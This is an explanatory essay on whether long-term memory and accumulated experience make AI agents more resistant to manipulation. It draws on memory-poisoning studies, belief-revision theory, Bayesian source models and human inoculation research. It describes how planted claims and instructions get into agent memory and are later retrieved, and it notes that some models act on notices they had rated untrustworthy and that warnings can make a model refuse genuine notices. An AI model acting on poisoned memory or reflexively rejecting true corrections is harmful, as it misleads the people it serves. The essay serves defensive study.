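# Does accumulated experience make AI agents more resistant to manipulation?

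## What counts as experience, manipulation and resistance

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as searching the web, sending email, editing files or placing orders, often over many steps and sessions. Many agents also keep records of what they have read and done, and consult them later. These records make an agent more useful, and good records let it check new claims against what it already has. But records can also preserve a falsehood after the session in which the agent encountered it. Researchers don't yet know which effect is stronger, or under what conditions. Work on this question draws on formal theories of belief, psychology and a fast-growing body of experiments with agents.

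A hypothetical purchasing assistant has worked for a manufacturer for eight months. Its records cover about forty deliveries from one valve supplier, two late shipments, and a safety certificate that a buyer checked in March. The assistant then reads on a web page that the supplier has lost its certificate, a false claim planted by a competitor. A second copy of the assistant, with the same model and tools but no records, reads the same page. The new copy might be easier to fool because it has nothing that contradicts the claim. But the older copy's records could also mislead it, since they may include a note that the website is reliable or a note that the competitor planted in May. And if the certificate really had lapsed, the older copy might wrongly reject the claim because of the March check.

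Manipulation here means deliberately placing false or hostile content where an agent will read it. The content may be an instruction or a false statement, like the one about the certificate. When it enters an agent's long-term memory and affects later sessions, researchers call this memory poisoning. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that misstates where a user wants invoices sent. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, while an agent that stores the false preference might leak every later one as well.

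### Four kinds of experience

Both copies of the purchasing assistant have the same trained-in knowledge, which is what the model learned in training and holds in its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Both also have a context, the text that the model can read when it answers or acts, such as the user's request and the pages it has just opened. Only the older copy has anything in long-term memory, the records that software keeps outside the model and brings back into the context in later sessions. It is also the only copy that has had the chance to draw lessons from its own work, such as a rule to confirm bank details by telephone before a first payment.

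Several systems produce such lessons automatically. ReasoningBank, which *Learning on the Job* (2026) reviews, distils strategies from both successes and failures, and a language model supplies the verdict on which was which. A wrong verdict can therefore produce a wrong lesson without any attacker. Lessons usually sit in memory as text, like other records, but they do a different job. A stored fact informs a decision, whereas a stored procedure sets out what to do next, and for that reason Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, regard procedures as the higher-impact target. (The vocabulary varies. "Experiential memory" means stored lessons to Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, while other researchers reserve the word for lasting changes to the model itself.)

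Those lasting changes are rare in deployed agents. Developers usually train a model, freeze its parameters, evaluate it and then release it, according to *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026). They update the parameters later, in separate rounds of training. When a chatbot recalls a user's name, it is looking the name up in its context.

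*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) expresses this as a formula. An agent's output X follows a distribution P(X | θ, C), where θ stands for the parameters and C for the context. In most deployed agents θ is the same in every session, so eight months of purchasing can affect the next decision only through C. The paper compares this to a person who writes a lesson in a diary. The lesson helps only if the person consults the diary and finds the right page. If the two copies of the assistant retrieve nothing about the supplier from memory, they have the same parameters and the same context, so their outputs follow the same distribution.

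Xu and colleagues also quantify the diary comparison. They imagine a field with k basic concepts, in which each task combines two of them. They assume that the frozen model, even with good examples in its context, gets at most a share *a* of unfamiliar combinations right. To reach an overall accuracy of 1 − δ, the memory must then hold at least (1 − δ − *a*)/(1 − *a*) of all possible pairs. Twenty concepts make 190 pairs, so if *a* is 60% and the target is 90%, the memory needs at least 143 of them. A learner that changes its parameters can need far fewer if the rule behind the combinations is simple. The theorem concerns competence at tasks, not deception, and it does not apply where the model can already work out new combinations from its context. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a file of past scams will protect an agent much against a new kind of scam.

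Some models' parameters are not fixed, though so far only in research. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion parameters that edited its own parameters and gained 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen. *ENGRAM* (2026) moves checked experience from stored records into the parameters. It removes the records only after comparing the updated model without them against the old model with them. If methods like these spread, a falsehood could end up in the parameters, where nobody can simply delete it.

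### How a falsehood moves through memory

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a stored record into six phases. Two cover sharing records between agents and removing them. The other four form the ordinary working cycle: write, store, retrieve and use. The false claim about the certificate has to get through all four before the supplier loses an order.

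An agent writes to memory when a user asks it to, when its standing instructions tell it to keep anything relevant, when a long conversation needs compressing, or when it turns a finished task into a procedure. A strict policy on what to keep can stop a false claim at this stage, but screening the claim's wording probably can't. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested 360 plainly worded false memories on a four-stage filter that did well against hidden instructions, and the filter blocked none of them. One gave the number of playlists a user had on a music service as 15 instead of 20. Nothing in such a sentence looks wrong, and a filter could spot the error only if it already had the correct answer. Software can still record the claim's provenance, meaning where it came from and whether anyone checked it.

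Storing often involves consolidation, in which a model rewrites conversations or events into shorter facts, summaries or rules. This is a good time to compare the claim with the March certificate and flag the conflict. But consolidation can also make matters worse. Lin and colleagues cite experiments in which models sometimes stored a claim in more confident terms than the user had used. For example, "A website reports that the supplier has lost its certificate" may become "supplier not certified", which omits both the source and the doubt.

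Weeks later a buyer asks for valves, and the retrieval step selects a handful of records, usually by their similarity to the request. The planted note is ranked against forty delivery notes and may not be selected. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the memory system had stored the planted text word for word, but its search results omitted it. Designers can also rank records from untrusted channels lower. Karunanidhi found that a heavy penalty on such records restored much of the accuracy an agent had lost under attack, raising it from 32% to 70%, in a collection where most untrusted records were harmless. In another collection, where the correct answers had also arrived through untrusted channels, the same penalty excluded all the evidence and accuracy fell to 4%.

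Even if the note reaches the context, the model can still disregard it or look the certificate up in an official register. In four of the five memory systems that Yang and colleagues tested with ordinary planted text, only about a quarter of retrievals led to the behaviour the attacker wanted. But the model's judgement alone is not a reliable defence. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that after rating a false notice untrustworthy, models often still carried out its request.

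### What the success rates measure

Researchers track planted content through this cycle with three rates. Roughly, the insertion success rate is how often the content gets into memory, the retrieval success rate is how often it is later retrieved, and the attack success rate is how often it changes what the agent does. The names are much more consistent across papers than the definitions are.

Yang and colleagues count an insertion when memory holds an exact copy, a reworded version or a fragment of the planted text. Their retrieval rate is the share of all later sessions in which such content reaches the agent's context. They use "attack success" only for the session in which the agent first reads the planted text. They call later effects "behavioural reach" and measure them as either the share of runs with at least one later success or the share of later tasks affected.

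Dash and colleagues, by contrast, count an "attack success" when the planted content enters the agent's memory. They count a "retrieval success" when the agent's later behaviour reflects the planted instruction, and they measure this only in cases where the content entered memory. Attack success averaged 67% for an agent called Hermes and 34% for another called OpenClaw, while retrieval success averaged 65% and 17%. The chance that an attack works from start to finish is lower. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and averaging the results gives roughly 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw.

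Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) provide a third usage in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. They attacked an agent that answers questions about hospital patients. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, their "injection success rate" fell from 100% to 27% when the memory held six legitimate records before the attack. They attribute the drop to the planted records being less likely to be among the three the agent retrieves, so the rate partly measures retrieval.

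Planted memories can be stored far more often than they take effect. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that the deployed ChatGPT and Claude assistants each stored planted memories in 24 of 25 attempts. In separate tests with an external memory manager, attacks on a model's answers succeeded from start to finish 41% to 74% of the time when the later question was close to the planted topic, but at most 1% of the time when it was far from that topic.

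### Why rejecting falsehoods is only half of resistance

Useful resistance means rejecting false claims while still accepting true corrections. Attack success rate measures only the first, so an agent that stores nothing and believes nothing would have a rate of zero. Karunanidhi similarly objects that the measure cannot distinguish a memory that withstood an attack from one that the attack made useless.

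Suppose four agents each read 100 false claims and 100 true ones.

| Agent | False claims rejected | True claims accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Lenient | 90 | 80 | 2.1 |
| Strict | 97 | 60 | 2.1 |

If a test contains only false claims, an agent that rejects everything gets the highest score, even though it is useless. *GeoContext* (2026), which tests whether models can verify the location of a photograph, makes the same point about a model that answers no to every question. To avoid this problem, a test should measure discrimination, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, separately from response bias, a general tendency to accept or reject claims. *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 31 studies of people, makes the same distinction.

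Discrimination and response bias are measures from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of true claims that an agent accepts and F the share of false claims that it accepts. Discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. An agent that accepts true and false claims at the same rate has a d′ of zero. Response bias is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], and an agent with a higher c is more reluctant to accept any claim. The lenient and strict agents have almost the same d′, but c is 0.2 for the lenient one and 0.8 for the strict one. The strict agent accepts fewer false claims because it is more cautious about all claims, and it is no better at telling true claims from false ones.

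Different ways of scoring discrimination can give different results. *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the common practice of subtracting the average rating of false items from that of true ones. On this measure the lenient agent scores 70 and the strict one 57, so they no longer tie. Guay and colleagues also stress that people meet far more true content than false, so blanket scepticism makes them reject many true claims. If 10 claims in 1,000 are false, the lenient agent accepts one of them and the strict agent accepts fewer than one on average. For that small gain, the strict agent rejects 396 true claims, while the lenient agent rejects 198.

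This problem affects real defences. When Kanaan and colleagues gave Gemini-3.6-Flash a plain warning, without the refuted examples that psychologists use in inoculation, its rate of harmful actions on false notices fell from 29% to 7%, but its rate of correct actions on genuine notices also fell, from 89% to 48%. The difference between the two rates shrank from 60 points to 41, so the warning mostly made the model more reluctant to act on any notice, false or genuine.

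Stored records complicate the scoring further because they can make an agent's bias depend on the claim. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) measured myside bias in people, which is a lower threshold for accepting claims that fit their existing views. One explanation they discuss is that people hold strong prior beliefs, even if they have no wish to protect them, and this explanation isn't specific to humans. Suppose an agent accepts every claim that agrees with its records and rejects every claim that disagrees, and its records are right on 90 topics out of 100. Given one true claim on each topic, it accepts 90. Given only true claims that contradict its records, it accepts none. A test can therefore include many true claims and still miss this failure if the claims agree with the agent's records.

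### Protection and entrenchment

Under the protection hypothesis, accumulated experience helps an agent tell true claims from false ones. True records contradict a planted falsehood, compete with it for retrieval, and give the model correct examples to follow. If so, an agent with a longer history should accept fewer false claims and about as many true corrections as before. Under the entrenchment hypothesis, experience makes whatever an agent already holds harder to change, whether it is true or false. The agent should then accept fewer false claims and fewer true corrections as records accumulate, and a falsehood that arrived early should become harder to remove.

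Both hypotheses predict that attacks will succeed less often, so only a test with true corrections can tell them apart. The hospital experiment by Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues has a result that looks like protection. The share of attacks that changed GPT-4o-mini's answer fell from 62% with an empty memory to under 7% with six legitimate records in place. The attacks tried to redirect questions about one patient to another patient's file, and the redirection was always false. If the hospital had really moved the file, the same six records might also have led the model to ignore a true notice. Lin and colleagues describe evidence of entrenchment from a study in which agents built new skills out of old ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, and also removing the skills built from them recovered more, but not all of it.

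Both hypotheses can hold at once, even for a single agent. If the competitor's page appears in the eighth month, the agent has forty delivery notes and a checked certificate as evidence against it. But if the page appears in the first week, the agent may record the supplier as uncertified, order elsewhere, and accumulate eight months of records without anyone having a reason to check the claim.

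## What theories of belief change predict

Theories of belief change describe how a consistent thinker should revise its beliefs when new information arrives. Logicians, philosophers, psychologists and economists have developed them, mostly for an ideal agent that forgets nothing and sees everything its beliefs imply. No language model meets that ideal, so the theories can't predict how often an attack will work. They can show under which assumptions a long record of experience protects an agent from manipulation, and when it instead makes the agent harder to correct.

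### What an agent gives up first

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the dominant logical model of belief change, known by their initials as AGM, in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that includes everything those sentences imply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three ways to change K. Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing. Contraction removes a sentence, along with enough others that K no longer implies it. Revision adds a sentence that may contradict K and removes others as needed to keep the result consistent. To revise by p, the agent contracts by not-p and then expands by p, so K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

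Logic alone rarely settles which beliefs to remove. Suppose the purchasing assistant believes that the valve supplier's certificate is valid and that a certain trade website is never wrong. It then learns that the website reports the certificate as lapsed, so it must give up one of the two old beliefs. Gärdenfors proposed making this choice with an ordering of beliefs that he named epistemic entrenchment. The more entrenched a belief is, the more reluctant the agent is to give it up. Revision by p keeps every old belief that is more entrenched than ¬p, then adds p and whatever follows. The assistant therefore concludes that the certificate has lapsed if its trust in the website is more entrenched, or that the website can be wrong if its belief in the certificate is more entrenched.

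Gärdenfors tied a belief's entrenchment to its usefulness in inquiry, so a law of nature ranks above a single observation. None of the formal conditions on this ranking refers to truth. A false belief can therefore rank near the top if the agent relies on it for many other conclusions.

Even the most entrenched belief about the world gives way, though, if an input directly contradicts it, because AGM's success postulate requires the revised belief set, K \* p, to contain p. In the example, the input was "the website reports a lapse", so the assistant could conclude that the website was wrong. If the input is simply "the certificate has lapsed", the assistant has to believe it, and eight months of records affect only which other beliefs it gives up. This is one reason it matters that consolidation can drop the source of a claim. Without the source, an assistant following AGM can't accept the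 input and doubt the source instead of its earlier belief.

Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl (1997) added postulates for repeated revision. One of them requires that when a later input contradicts an earlier one, the agent ends up with the beliefs that the later input alone would have produced. Whichever comes later, a planted falsehood or a true correction, therefore completely erases the other, so the agent is as easy to correct as it is to fool. Jin and Thielscher point out in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised* that the postulates also allow an agent to cancel everything it has newly learned as soon as one fact contradicts its current beliefs.

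*Credibility Limited Revision* (Hansson, Fermé and colleagues, 2001) drops the success postulate because actual agents often reject what they hear. It adds a set C of credible sentences. If an input is in C, the agent revises by it in the AGM way, and otherwise K stays unchanged. One way to define C is to pick some core beliefs and count an input as credible only if it is consistent with them. If "the certificate is valid" is a core belief, the agent rejects the competitor's claim, but it also rejects a true notice from the certifying body that the certificate is invalid. The construction lets an agent refuse inputs, but it doesn't specify which sentences should be in C, and an error in the core can't be corrected by any input that contradicts it.

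### Degrees of firmness

AGM starts with an agent's beliefs and an ordering of how entrenched they are, but a revision produces only new beliefs, not a new ordering. This gap matters for a long-lived agent, which may have to revise its beliefs many times. Huber's *Ranking Theory* gives the example of Sophia, who believes that weather forecasts are always right. She hears a forecast of rain for Tuesday, but Tuesday is sunny. Either she misheard or forecasts are fallible, and AGM gives her no way to choose, because it doesn't determine how entrenched those beliefs are after the first revision.

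Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory (1988) closed the gap by giving every proposition a numerical rank, which is the degree to which the agent disbelieves it. A rank of zero means no disbelief, and an agent believes A when ¬A has a rank above zero. The rank of "A or B" is the lower of the two separate ranks. New evidence shifts the rank of a proposition by n relative to its negation. It doesn't change the differences in rank among the cases where the proposition is true, or among those where it is false. The result is again a set of ranks, so the agent can apply the same rule to the next piece of evidence.

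Suppose the experienced assistant disbelieves "the certificate has lapsed" to rank 5, while the new copy has no opinion, which is rank 0. Suppose also that each web page reporting the lapse lowers the rank by two. After one page, the new copy believes the certificate has lapsed, while the experienced assistant has only moved from 5 to 3. After three pages, the experienced assistant believes it too. If one competitor wrote all three, the assistant has counted the same evidence three times. The theory can't prevent this mistake because it doesn't determine n, the number of ranks a piece of evidence counts for. *Ranking Theory*, by Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, describes n as a free parameter that depends on how the information arrived. Much of the practical problem of manipulation lies in choosing n.

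### How a track record slows change

Probability theory gives a more specific explanation of why a long record makes an agent's estimate harder to shift. Suppose each report about the supplier is good or bad, and the agent wants to estimate the share of deliveries that go well. It can represent its uncertainty with a Beta distribution, a standard choice for repeated yes-or-no events. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) also uses this distribution for the reliability of sources. If the agent starts with Beta(1,1), which treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its estimate after g good and b bad reports is (g + 1)/(g + b + 2).

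| History | Estimate before | Five new reports | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | Bad, and false | 0.14 |
| 90 good and 10 bad, true | 0.89 | Bad, and false | 0.85 |
| 10 good and 90 bad, false | 0.11 | Good, and true | 0.15 |

Five new reports barely change the experienced agent's estimate. That is the right response when its history is true and the reports are false, but the same thing happens when the history is false and the reports are true. The old estimate counts as g + b + 2 reports, so five new ones get 5/7 of the weight in the fresh agent and 5/107 in the experienced one, whether or not they are true. If the good supplier had really begun to fail, five true bad reports would have moved the estimate from 0.89 to 0.85, just as the false ones did.

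So a true history improves the agent's estimate, but it doesn't help the agent recognise which new reports are false. The agent with the false history can still recover, but it needs 80 true good reports in a row to get back to 0.50. The error is permanent only if the agent is certain. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities, an agent that accepts a planted claim as a fact gives it a probability of 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the agent then cannot update on the claim's negation.

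Under simple counting, the order of the reports makes no difference. Ninety false reports followed by five true ones lead to the same estimate as five true ones followed by ninety false ones. Simple counting therefore doesn't make an *early* falsehood especially hard to remove, as the entrenchment hypothesis predicts. That effect requires the early belief to influence what evidence arrives later or how the agent interprets it. For example, the assistant that was fooled in its first week stops ordering from the supplier, so it never receives the good deliveries that would have corrected its belief.

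The Beta model also assumes that the supplier's quality never changes. Belief-change theorists distinguish between revision, where the agent learns more about an unchanged world, and updating, where the world has changed. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proposed handling the difference by attaching a time to every sentence. With dates attached, "certified in March" and "lapsed in November" are compatible. The assistant can then accept a true notice in November without deciding that the buyer's check in March was wrong, but the dates don't help it detect a false notice.

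### When the source is in doubt

Five reports from a careful inspector should count for more than five from a competitor, and often the agent doesn't know which it has. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) modelled an agent that judges a claim and its source together. The source is either perfectly truthful or a coin flip, meaning that its reports have no connection with the truth. Let h be the agent's belief in H, say that the certificate is valid, and let t be its trust, the probability that the source is truthful. A truthful source reports "not H" only if H is false, and a coin flip does so half the time. The total probability of hearing "not H" is therefore D = t(1 − h) + (1 − t)/2. Bayes' rule then gives

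- new belief in H = h(1 − t)/2 ÷ D
- new trust in the source = t(1 − h) ÷ D

Suppose the source is equally likely to be truthful or to answer at random, so t is 0.5, and it reports that H is false. An agent with no opinion on H lowers its belief in H from 0.50 to 0.25 and trusts the source as much as before. An agent that starts at 0.95 drops only to 0.86, while its trust in the source falls from 0.50 to 0.09. The confident agent discounts the report mostly by concluding that the source is unreliable.

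People appear to reason somewhat like this. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) gave volunteers expected claims, such as a nurse recommending plenty to drink for a severe cough, and unexpected ones, such as a nurse recommending Valium for it. The volunteers lowered their trust in sources that made unexpected claims, and they gave less weight to claims from sources they trusted less.

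The effect of further reports depends on what the agent remembers. Merdes and colleagues distinguish a global method, which keeps all the reports and evaluates them together, from a local one, which keeps only the latest belief and the latest trust in the source and updates them with each new report. The results below for each method assume that the source repeats "not H" and that, if it answers by coin flip, it flips again for each report.

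| Reports of "not H" | Belief in H, all reports kept | Trust, all reports kept | Belief in H, only conclusions kept | Trust, only conclusions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.83 | under 0.01 |

The agent that keeps the reports can recognize that a source answering at random, like a coin toss, would rarely give the same answer five times. It therefore trusts the source again and changes its mind. The agent that keeps only its conclusions has distrusted the source since the first report, so later reports have little effect. Merdes and colleagues regard the global method as correct by Bayesian standards but doubt that real agents can follow it, since they would have to remember every report and recompute. An AI agent with long-term memory could store the reports, but consolidation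 tends to replace them with conclusions.

A competitor can also exploit the global method by repeating "not H" five times. The model does not allow for a consistent liar, so the repetition would count as a sign of honesty. Erik Olsson (2011) allows for liars by giving the source any reliability from 0 to 1. A report from a source that is right less than half the time is then evidence for the opposite. This helps against a real liar, but an agent that is confidently wrong may take an honest source for a liar, and then each true correction strengthens the agent's error.

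In both models, the agent judges a source using its own beliefs, which may be the very beliefs that need correcting. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* (Merdes, 2018) reports simulations in which this strategy fails systematically in unfavourable conditions, but can beat a fixed guess about the source if the agent's background knowledge is accurate enough. An agent can instead compare a source's past reports with what actually happened, which *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) calls outcome-based updating. If the assistant has recorded that a website announced twelve late shipments and that eleven did arrive late, it can judge the website without relying on its opinion of the certificate. A history of checked outcomes is probably the kind of experience that most helps an agent tell reliable sources from unreliable ones.

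### May an agent ignore what it knows to be misleading?

The Bayesian agents described so far all give some weight to a report that contradicts what they believe. The dogmatism paradox seems to justify ignoring such a report completely. Saul Kripke presented it in a 1972 lecture, later printed as *On Two Paradoxes of Knowledge*, and Gilbert Harman published a version in *Thought* (1973). Suppose the assistant knows that the certificate is valid. Any evidence that the certificate has lapsed is then misleading, because it supports something false. The assistant can work this out, so it knows that all such evidence is misleading. It should disregard evidence that it knows to be misleading, so it may decide today to disregard anything it ever reads against the certificate.

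Harman replies that knowledge can be lost. The assistant knows today that contrary evidence would be misleading, but once a serious notice arrives from the certifying body, the assistant may no longer know that the certificate is valid. If so, it has no basis for dismissing the notice. Roy Sorensen (1988) made a related point about the conditional "if a notice reports a lapse, the notice is misleading". The assistant can know this only while it has no such notice. When one arrives, the grounds for the conditional weaken, so the assistant can't use it to dismiss the notice.

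Harman's reply assumes that an agent reconsiders what it knows when new evidence comes in. In Kripke's version of the argument, the agent resolves never to look at contrary evidence, so it won't meet the notice that would have destroyed its knowledge. If the agent does know, this policy also protects it from being misled, but an agent that is wrong and thinks it knows would adopt the same policy for the same reasons. An AI agent can store such a resolution as a lesson, such as "ignore reports that this supplier's certificate has lapsed", which would keep it from reconsidering when those reports arrive.

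Thomas Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, noted that people who hold on to their views seldom reason in Kripke's way. His main example was a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't, and both sides reported becoming more convinced of their views. They had examined the unwelcome study harder, rather than ignoring it, and found more flaws and alternative explanations.

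Kelly argued that examining unwelcome evidence harder is more reasonable than it looks. Looking for flaws in a study is legitimate, and the flaws are real evidence. The two sides end up with different evidence because each has found problems that the other didn't look for, and each may be responding correctly to what it now has. The order of evidence can therefore matter even to a reasonable person, because an early belief determines which later claims they examine closely. But Kelly added that people who know they examine unwelcome evidence harder also know that their collection of flaws is one-sided, and this should make them less confident.

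The same thing could easily happen to an agent that verifies a claim only when it conflicts with memory. This is a sensible way to save effort and would catch the competitor's page, but it would also let through every false claim that agrees with a false record in its memory.

### First impressions and opposite conclusions

Unlike Kelly's subjects, who read the evidence selectively but accurately, the agent modelled in Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag's *First Impressions Matter* (1999) sometimes misreads it. One of two hypotheses is true, and each signal points to the true one with probability θ, which is above one half. The agent starts neutral. Whenever it leans toward one hypothesis, it has probability q of misreading a signal against that hypothesis as a signal for it. It doesn't know it does this, and otherwise follows Bayes' rule.

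If signals are right 60% of the time (θ = 0.6) and an agent misreads 30% of the signals that contradict its current leaning (q = 0.3), an agent that leans towards the false hypothesis will see support for it in 58% of signals. Of these, 40 percentage points are signals that really do point the wrong way, and 18 are correct signals that it misreads. More evidence therefore tends to push the agent deeper into error, as it does whenever q is greater than 1 − 1/(2θ), which is about 17% here. The first signal sets the agent's leaning, and it is wrong 40% of the time. Some agents that start out wrong recover, but with these numbers about 23% of all agents become ever more certain of the falsehood and never recover, whereas none would without the misreading.

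This entrenchment is much worse than in the Beta example, where enough true evidence always corrects the belief. But it depends on strong assumptions. The agent has to be unaware of its bias, since an agent that knew q could correct for it, and the misreading has to be permanent. A person usually can't recover the original signal, but software can store the original text with the agent's interpretation, so a later check could find the error.

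Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp (2014) argued in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* that two agents can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence without either being biased. If two Bayesian agents agree on how strongly the evidence favours a hypothesis, it must move both in the same direction. But the evidence often also depends on other factors, such as the reliability of its source, and the agents may disagree about those. Suppose two agents read on a website that a certificate has lapsed. One had given the lapse a probability of 0.60 and thinks the website is right 80% of the time. The other had given it 0.40 and thinks the website is right only 30% of the time, perhaps because a competitor runs it. Bayes' rule raises the first agent's probability to 0.86 and lowers the second's to 0.22. Jern and colleagues worked out which relationships between hypotheses,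 evidence and other factors allow polarization, and in an experiment people's beliefs tended to move in the directions the analysis predicted.

The defence shows only that the agents' conclusions follow from their starting assumptions. Those assumptions may still be unreasonable, and at most one of the two agents is getting closer to the truth. The defence is also hard to apply to an agent whose beliefs regularly move towards what it already believed. By its own estimates, a Bayesian agent can't expect the next piece of evidence to raise its belief on average, because if it did, it should have raised the belief already. Such regular movement is therefore a sign of bias or badly wrong assumptions, and experiments on long conversations measure it with the Martingale score.

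### When a larger memory helps the manipulator

In the Beta example, the manipulator adds false reports, and a long record dilutes them. *Memory Manipulation* (Leung, October 2026) presents an economic model with the opposite result for large memories. In that model, the manipulator influences which genuine memories are recalled, without adding new ones.

The model has two possible states of the world, equally likely at the start. A person has collected M honest but imperfect signals and recalls each one with some probability. The manipulator favours state 1, so it raises the chance that the person recalls signals for state 1 and lowers the chance for signals against it. The person knows these chances exactly and corrects for them, but doesn't know M, only how likely each value of M is.

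The correction makes manipulation backfire. If favourable memories come to mind easily and the person still recalls none, there probably aren't many, which is evidence against state 1. When the person has more memories, the favourable ones they recall outweigh this inference. The effect is clear in an example where each signal is right 75% of the time, the person recalls 90% of favourable signals and 20% of unfavourable ones, and the number of memories follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of two.

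| Actual number of memories | Average belief in the favoured state |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.63 |

Without manipulation, the average belief is 0.50 in every row. Manipulation leaves the average across all memory sizes at 0.50, because a Bayesian who knows the chances of recall can't be shifted on average. It lowers belief among people with few memories and raises it among people with many.

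Leung proves that as memories accumulate, a person can become certain of a falsehood, which is worse than a shift in belief. This happens in the example because, when state 1 is false, each memory has a 22.5% chance of being recalled as evidence for state 1 and only a 15% chance of being recalled as evidence against it, so the recalled evidence supports the falsehood on average.

Someone who knows about the manipulation can still end up very wrong because their correction depends on how many memories they *expect* to have failed to recall. With a Poisson distribution, that number stays constant however much they recall, while the slanted evidence keeps growing. "Large" in this model therefore means large compared with what the person expected. If the person knew M, the result would disappear: the average would be 0.50 at every size, and more memories would lead towards the truth. The result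 also requires very large memories to be rare enough. If they are more common, as in a geometric distribution, each recalled signal suggests a bigger memory with more left out, so the correction grows and the manipulation is no longer certain to succeed against all large memories.

The field evidence Leung cites is only suggestive. In one retailer's advertising experiment, people aged 65 and over made up 5% of customers but accounted for 40% of the effect on purchases. Age is a rough stand-in for how many memories a person has, and older customers differ from younger ones in many other ways.

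The two models give different predictions because they describe different attacks. The Beta agent counts every record it has, so a planted report is weighed against all of them. The person in Leung's model sees only a selection, and a bigger store gives whoever controls the selection more to choose from. AI agents differ from this person in two ways. Leung's result depends on the person not knowing M, but an agent's software can count the records in its store. And an AI model with no information that its retrieval is slanted will not correct for the slant, so the protective backfire disappears as well. In the example, a person with one memory who made no correction would average 0.59 instead of 0.43.

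Planted records can both add false evidence and displace genuine records when records compete for retrieval. Suppose the assistant has 90 good and 10 bad reports on the supplier, and a competitor plants three false bad ones. An assistant that counts all 103 reports estimates the supplier's reliability at 0.87. An assistant that retrieves only three reports, all of them planted, estimates it at 0.20, the same as if it had no earlier reports.

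## Human studies of warnings and practice against manipulation

Since about 1960, psychologists have tested whether practice against manipulation helps people resist it later. Most of this work builds on William McGuire's inoculation theory. McGuire proposed that a weakened attack on a belief could prepare a person to resist a stronger one, just as a vaccine containing a weakened virus prepares the body to fight a stronger virus.

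McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, argued that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding counterarguments. They stay confident but get no practice in answering objections, much like a person who grows up in a germ-free room and has no immunity. He expected the problem to be worst for "cultural truisms", beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as the idea that people should brush their teeth after every meal.

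In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) describe two parts of a typical treatment. The first is threat, which motivates people to defend a belief by making them realise that others may attack it. The threat can come from an explicit warning or from the surprise of meeting a counterargument. The second part is a set of weak counterarguments, each with a refutation that people can use to defend the belief.

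### McGuire's experiments

McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published the first test in 1961. Some students read arguments against a truism along with refutations of them, some read only arguments in its favour, and some read nothing. A few days later they all read a strong attack on the truism. The students who had read refutations changed their minds least.

The original article omitted the statistics needed to calculate the size of the effect, so Fransen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 679 Dutch students. The truisms were that antibiotics have greatly benefited mankind and that investing in education is important. Students rated their belief on a 15-point scale after the treatment and again after an attack two to seven days later. Belief fell by 2.2 points with no treatment, 2.4 with supportive arguments and 1.4 with inoculation. Because the inoculated students gave slightly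 lower ratings before the attack, they finished only 0.6 points above the untreated ones. For the antibiotics truism alone, the difference between inoculation and no treatment was not statistically significant.

In a follow-up with 168 students, McGuire tested whether refuting some arguments protects people against others. The students read all the messages, including the attack, in a single session. Without any attack or defence, their average belief in four health truisms was 12.4 out of 15.

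| Read before the attack | Belief after an attack with the refuted arguments | Belief after an attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 9.9 |
| Supportive arguments | – | 10.5 |
| Refutations | 12.2 | 10.0 |
| Both | 11.5 | 11.3 |

Refutations alone gave almost complete protection against the arguments they covered, but they helped against new arguments only when combined with supportive arguments. In two earlier experiments, refutations alone had also protected against new arguments, but the attack came two days or a week later. McGuire suspected that people need that time to think of their own reasons for the belief. If he was right, an AI agent that only stores a refutation would miss this delayed benefit.

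When no attack followed, the supportive arguments raised belief more than any other treatment, to 13.5, but they did not significantly protect it against an attack. So a person's confidence in a belief is a poor guide to how well it will withstand attack.

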